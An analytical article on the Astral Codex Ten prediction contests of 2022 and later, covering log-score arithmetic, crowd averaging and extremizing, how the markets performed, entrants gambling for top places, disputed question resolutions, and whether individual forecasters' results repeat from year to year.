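Alexander wrote that these totals used only the 61 questions with market prices. But answering 50% to 61 questions gives a penalty of 42.3 points, and he reported 40.21. That is almost exactly the penalty for 58 questions, the number in the spreadsheet with both an outcome and a market price. The three rows without an outcome probably explain the difference.

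Alexander's rank is also slightly uncertain. He put himself at the 54th percentile, but the spreadsheet has him at the 51st on all 67 scored questions and the 49th on the 58 with prices. All three figures are near the middle, though he pointed out that he had gone first and everyone else could see his answers. He also calculated, quickly and without checking, that Yglesias would have placed at the 46th percentile and Vox at the 17th on the questions they had answered. Both had the same disadvantage as Alexander, and neither had chosen to enter.

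### Why the average did well

Part of the crowd's success is arithmetic. Suppose one person gives an event a 50% chance, another gives it 90%, and it doesn't happen. Their log score penalties are 0.69 and 2.30, which average 1.50, but the penalty for their average forecast of 70% is only 1.20. If the event does happen, the average forecast again does better, with a penalty of 0.36 against 0.40. The same is true whenever people disagree, so the average of all entries was bound to beat the mean entrant's score of 35.7.

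The average forecast beat 84% of the entrants. This was not guaranteed, because a few terrible entries made the mean score worse than the typical one. Two entrants in the spreadsheet scored above 70 on the full set of questions, where lower is better and answering 50% throughout would have scored 46. The average forecast also beat the median entrant by nearly three points, which is evidence that people's errors partly cancelled out.

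The entrants' errors would probably have cancelled out more if they had not started from Alexander's forecasts. Where he was badly wrong, as on inflation, he pulled the crowd's forecasts towards his mistake.

The superforecasters' results suggest that it helps to choose a crowd carefully. The combined forecast of the twelve superforecasters did better than that of all 508 entrants, and better than most of the twelve did alone. But twelve people are a small sample, and another twelve could easily have had a quite different median rank.

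### The adjusted aggregate

Marks and Neyman also tried to improve on simple averaging. In March 2022, Alexander published their combined forecasts on Astral Codex Ten, along with an account of their two-step method.

They began by converting each probability to odds and taking the geometric mean. For example, forecasts of 50%, 70% and 90% are odds of 1, 2.33 and 9. Their product is 21, and its cube root is 2.76, which is a probability of about 73%. The ordinary average is lower, at 70%, because it gives less weight to the confident forecast of 90%.

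They then extremized the result, moving it further from a starting probability representing what all the forecasters already knew. The reasoning is that if several people start from the same number and each moves up for a different reason, someone who knew all their reasons would move up more than they did on average. The organisers used Alexander's forecast as the starting point because every entrant had seen it.

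If Alexander had said 60%, or odds of 1.5, the pooled odds of 2.76 would be 1.84 times as high. The organisers' basic extremizing factor was 1.55, which had worked best on past Metaculus questions. They applied it as a power, and 1.84 to the power of 1.55 is 2.57. Multiplying Alexander's odds of 1.5 by 2.57 gives 3.86, or a probability of about 79%. Extremizing from 50% with the same factor would have given about 83%.

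The organisers extremized less when forecasters agreed closely, because they thought such forecasters were probably relying on the same information. They chose the size of this adjustment ad hoc, so nobody could reproduce their numbers from the factor of 1.55 alone.

These steps gained 0.2 points over the simple average. The largest gain came from the question of whether inflation would be below 3%. Alexander had said 80% and the entrants averaged 51%, which extremizing lowered to 35%. Inflation turned out to be far above 3%. The same procedure lowered the score when the entrants had moved away from Alexander's number in the wrong direction. He gave a 75% chance that the World Health Organization would name another COVID variant of concern, the entrants averaged 79%, and the aggregate rose to 85%, but the organisation named none.

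Before the results were in, Neyman wrote in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that there was "a ton of luck" in which method would do best, because most methods give similar numbers and the contest had few questions. A better aggregate than his could quite easily score worse. He also advised anyone designing a rival method not to look at the questions, since Russia had already invaded Ukraine and it would be tempting to pick a method that made the war look likely. The 2022 results therefore provide almost no evidence about whether extremizing works.

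### How good were the markets?

The most surprising result was that only two of the 508 entrants beat the Manifold market prices. Alexander hadn't thought the markets would be a fair test of anything. In March 2022 he wrote that most of them had only one or two bets and were "wildly off everyone else's guesses".

Marks, who collected the market prices, had to improvise some of them. For the question of whether unemployment would be below 5% in December, he started from a real-money price on the exchange Kalshi that implied a 92% chance that unemployment would never go above 6%. He converted this to an 80% chance of unemployment below 5%, without a principled method, and combined it with Manifold's 49% to get 73%. He found no market on the number of interest-rate rises, but a reader calculated a probability of 84% from the prices of interest-rate futures. The superforecasters averaged 57%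 on that question, and the Federal Reserve did raise rates more often than it had forecast. The "market" forecasts in these results therefore include both prices from a professional financial market and the guesses of a handful of people playing for fake money.

Unlike entrants, traders could research a question for as long as they liked, and Alexander thought this advantage might explain the whole result. Marks and Neyman objected that the markets were also handicapped by being tiny. They attributed the result to people mostly betting on questions they know something about, while the contest encouraged everyone to answer every question.

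The market prices finished 3.1 points ahead of the superforecasters' average, doing better on 34 questions and worse on 24. That gap could easily be chance, so it may need less explaining than either side thought. The difference varied so much between questions that 3.1 points is only about 1.2 standard errors, even assuming the questions were independent.

About a quarter of the lead came from a single question, whether Manifold would still be active at the end of the year. The market price implied a 91% chance, while the superforecasters gave 41%. Manifold's users presumably knew more about the site than most people, but they also had little reason to bet on its closure, since they could hardly have used their winnings if it closed.

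### Playing to win

The log score encourages people to report the probabilities they believe only if they want the best expected score. In the contest, entrants won recognition for finishing near the top but none for finishing 200th, and some of the best-placed entrants openly aimed for a top finish.

Suppose an entrant thinks a war has a 40% chance of happening, and whether it happens will decide three of the questions. Her honest forecast is 40% on each, but she could also enter 80% on each.

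| Answer to all three questions | Penalty if war comes | Penalty if it doesn't | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (honest) | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 80% (bold) | 0.7 | 4.8 | 3.2 |

The bold answer scores worse on average, but it gains two points if war breaks out. In 2022, two points was slightly more than the gap between the 84th and 96th percentiles. Someone who cares only about winning should take the gamble, because she probably would not have won with honest answers.

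Ryan Kupyn, a forecasting researcher at Amazon who came first, described doing much the same thing. He thought other people were underrating the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, and that an invasion would push inflation and asset prices, including cryptocurrency, away from what most people expected. He made bolder forecasts on those questions than he would have made on each one alone, because "last place was no worse than second". He also looked for outcomes that few other entrants would predict, since being right along with everyone else wouldn't help him win. He thought he would have done much worse than the average entrant if there had been no war.

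Zach Stein-Perlman, a forecaster at the research group AI Impacts, came eighth under a pseudonym several sentences long. He used it to dispute the entry form's claim that dishonest answers gave no strategic advantage. He wrote that he was being overconfident on purpose, because "I don't care about expected score, just probability of doing very well." He was telling the organisers in case they wanted to leave him out of their analysis.

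A prize can distort forecasts in other ways. A reader of Astral Codex Ten noticed that the 2023 contest had a couple of questions about events that were unlikely to happen without a nuclear war. Alexander would probably not pay out prizes after a nuclear war, so an entrant might as well predict that those events wouldn't happen.

Some successful entrants were cautious. Skerry, who works in finance, shared third place with PPV, a manual labourer who had never done any forecasting. Skerry put more weight than most people on nothing much changing. PPV stayed close to the published forecasts when in doubt and skipped many questions on which he expected to be average or worse. Kupyn did no research and gave some of the credit to luck. A few days before entering, he happened to talk to some people from the Philippines who were enthusiastic about Bongbong Marcos, who went on to win the presidency.

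Deliberate gambling makes the top places a poor guide to skill, because the gamblers who lost are at the bottom, where nobody asks about their methods. It also makes everyone who answered honestly look more skilled than they are, because most bold entries finish below them.

### Disputed questions and weak correlations

The order of the winners depended partly on how the organisers read three questions. After Alexander had sent out the prize emails, an entrant pointed out problems with these:

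- Yglesias had counted his forecast that Nancy Pelosi would announce her retirement as correct, but she had only said she would step down as Democratic leader, not leave Congress.
- Vox had called its forecast about a carbon cost of at least $100 a ton partially right, because the Biden administration had announced plans that might lead to one. It hadn't actually set one.
- The organisers had ruled that no cabinet-level official resigned. Eric Lander, Biden's science adviser, did resign, and his post was technically at cabinet level.

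The changes did not affect first or second place but altered third, fourth and fifth. Alexander gave prizes under both sets of rulings, so seven people counted as top-five finishers. A few entrants who had been very confident on these questions moved by several dozen places. The percentiles for crowds and markets barely changed.

The organisers also looked for groups that forecast better than others and found very little. Members of LessWrong, which teaches people to reason in probabilities, did not do significantly better than anyone else, which disappointed Alexander. Liberals had better raw scores than conservatives, and older people had better ones than younger people. But a few very bad scores can create such differences, so Neyman argued for comparing percentile ranks instead, and the differences disappeared in that comparison.

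Entrants who reported an IQ above 150 did almost as well as the superforecasters. This is weak evidence because people reported their own IQs, the group was small, and in the percentile ranks the effect appeared only when the organisers split the entrants at 150. If someone tests enough traits and cut-off points, one will probably look impressive by chance.

### The same tests a year later

The 2023 contest was a better test in several respects. About 3,300 people answered 50 questions in Blind Mode, without seeing anyone else's answers, and 460 entered Full Mode, where they could use other people's forecasts and unlimited research. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024) gave the results, though with a different scoring rule.

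| Forecast | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on everything | 11th | about average |
| Alexander | 54th | 88th |
| Top 2022 entrants who came back | top 15 places | 88th on average |
| Median superforecaster | 84th | 70th |
| Average of all entrants | 84th | 95th |
| Average of superforecasters | 97th | between 95th and 98th |
| Market prices | 99.5th | 89th (Manifold only) |
| Metaculus | did not take part | 99.5th |

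The later contest supported the finding about crowds most strongly. The average of all entrants rose from the 84th percentile to the 95th, as expected if seeing Alexander's numbers had made the 2022 crowd less accurate, though the different questions and scoring rule could also explain some of the rise. Averaging the superforecasters again did better than averaging everyone, but the typical superforecaster ranked lower than before, at the 70th percentile. That is probably the better estimate, because the later contest had more superforecasters, 56 in all.

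The result for markets did not hold up. Manifold's markets averaged about 150 traders each, but they scored worse than the median forecast of 150 randomly chosen entrants. Alexander had thought that bigger markets might "totally blow away all other participants", and he found the result odd enough to ask someone to check it. Metaculus made the best group forecast. It combines probabilities from its users, without any trading, and gives more weight to people with good records.

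That still leaves open how a large real-money market would do. In Astral Codex Ten's *Try The 2025 ACX/Metaculus Forecasting Contest* (2025), Alexander said he had hoped to test his belief that the betting site Polymarket usually does worse than Metaculus, but had never managed to arrange a test.

Answering 50% on every question beat only 11% of the field in 2022, but in 2023 it did about as well as the average entrant. In 2022, someone with no opinion could leave a question blank and get Alexander's answer, which was usually better than a guess of 50%. Readers of Astral Codex Ten suggested that the scoring rule's heavy penalties for confident mistakes explained some of the 2023 result. One had noticed a fair number of entries with 1% or 99% on everything, apparently to get as much variance as possible.

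### Luck and skill in individuals

Of the 15 best entrants in 2022, five entered again in 2023, and on average they came 395th. Alexander concluded that most winners have about 90th-percentile skill and owe the rest to luck. He did about as well as the five himself, coming 400th after finishing in the middle of the field in 2022. Five people who chose to come back are a small sample, and Alexander no longer had to compete with entrants who could copy him, but one year's rank is clearly a poor predictor of the next.

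The 2023 rankings were also uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 320* reported that the scoring criteria were ambiguous and that another reading of them produced different winners. The 2024 winners had to wait while Metaculus resolved a problem and some scores were recalculated, according to *Open Thread 369* (2025).

A few people have done well too often for luck to be a good explanation. Ezra Karger, research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, came seventh in 2022 and fourth in the 2023 Full Mode, or first under the other reading of the rules. He started from Manifold's prices and the forecasts of superforecasters whose answers on shares and Bitcoin seemed sensible, then changed the numbers where he strongly disagreed. A reader fairly objected that it's easier to beat other forecasts when you can see them first, but most of the other Full Mode entrants had the same opportunity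 and did worse.

Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, has the stronger record. He placed 20th in 2022, then 65th in Blind Mode and 12th in Full Mode in 2023. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* (2026) reported that he came first out of 2,975 in the 2025 contest.

Even consistently good forecasters tend to lose to a crowd. Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective* reports that the blogger came 138th out of 2,087 in 2024 and 218th out of 4,557 in 2025. His 2025 Brier score, the average squared gap between probability and outcome, was 0.21, while the Metaculus community's combined forecast scored a better 0.17. He was closer to the truth than the community on 13 of 32 questions.

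Two AI forecasting bots came 9th and 11th in the 2025 contest. As with the human winners, the best of several bots will look better than it is. But Metaculus's separate tests also show bots catching up with its professional forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led a team of the ten best bots by about 20 points per question. In the latest spring results, the lead was 1.25 points, too small to distinguish from chance.
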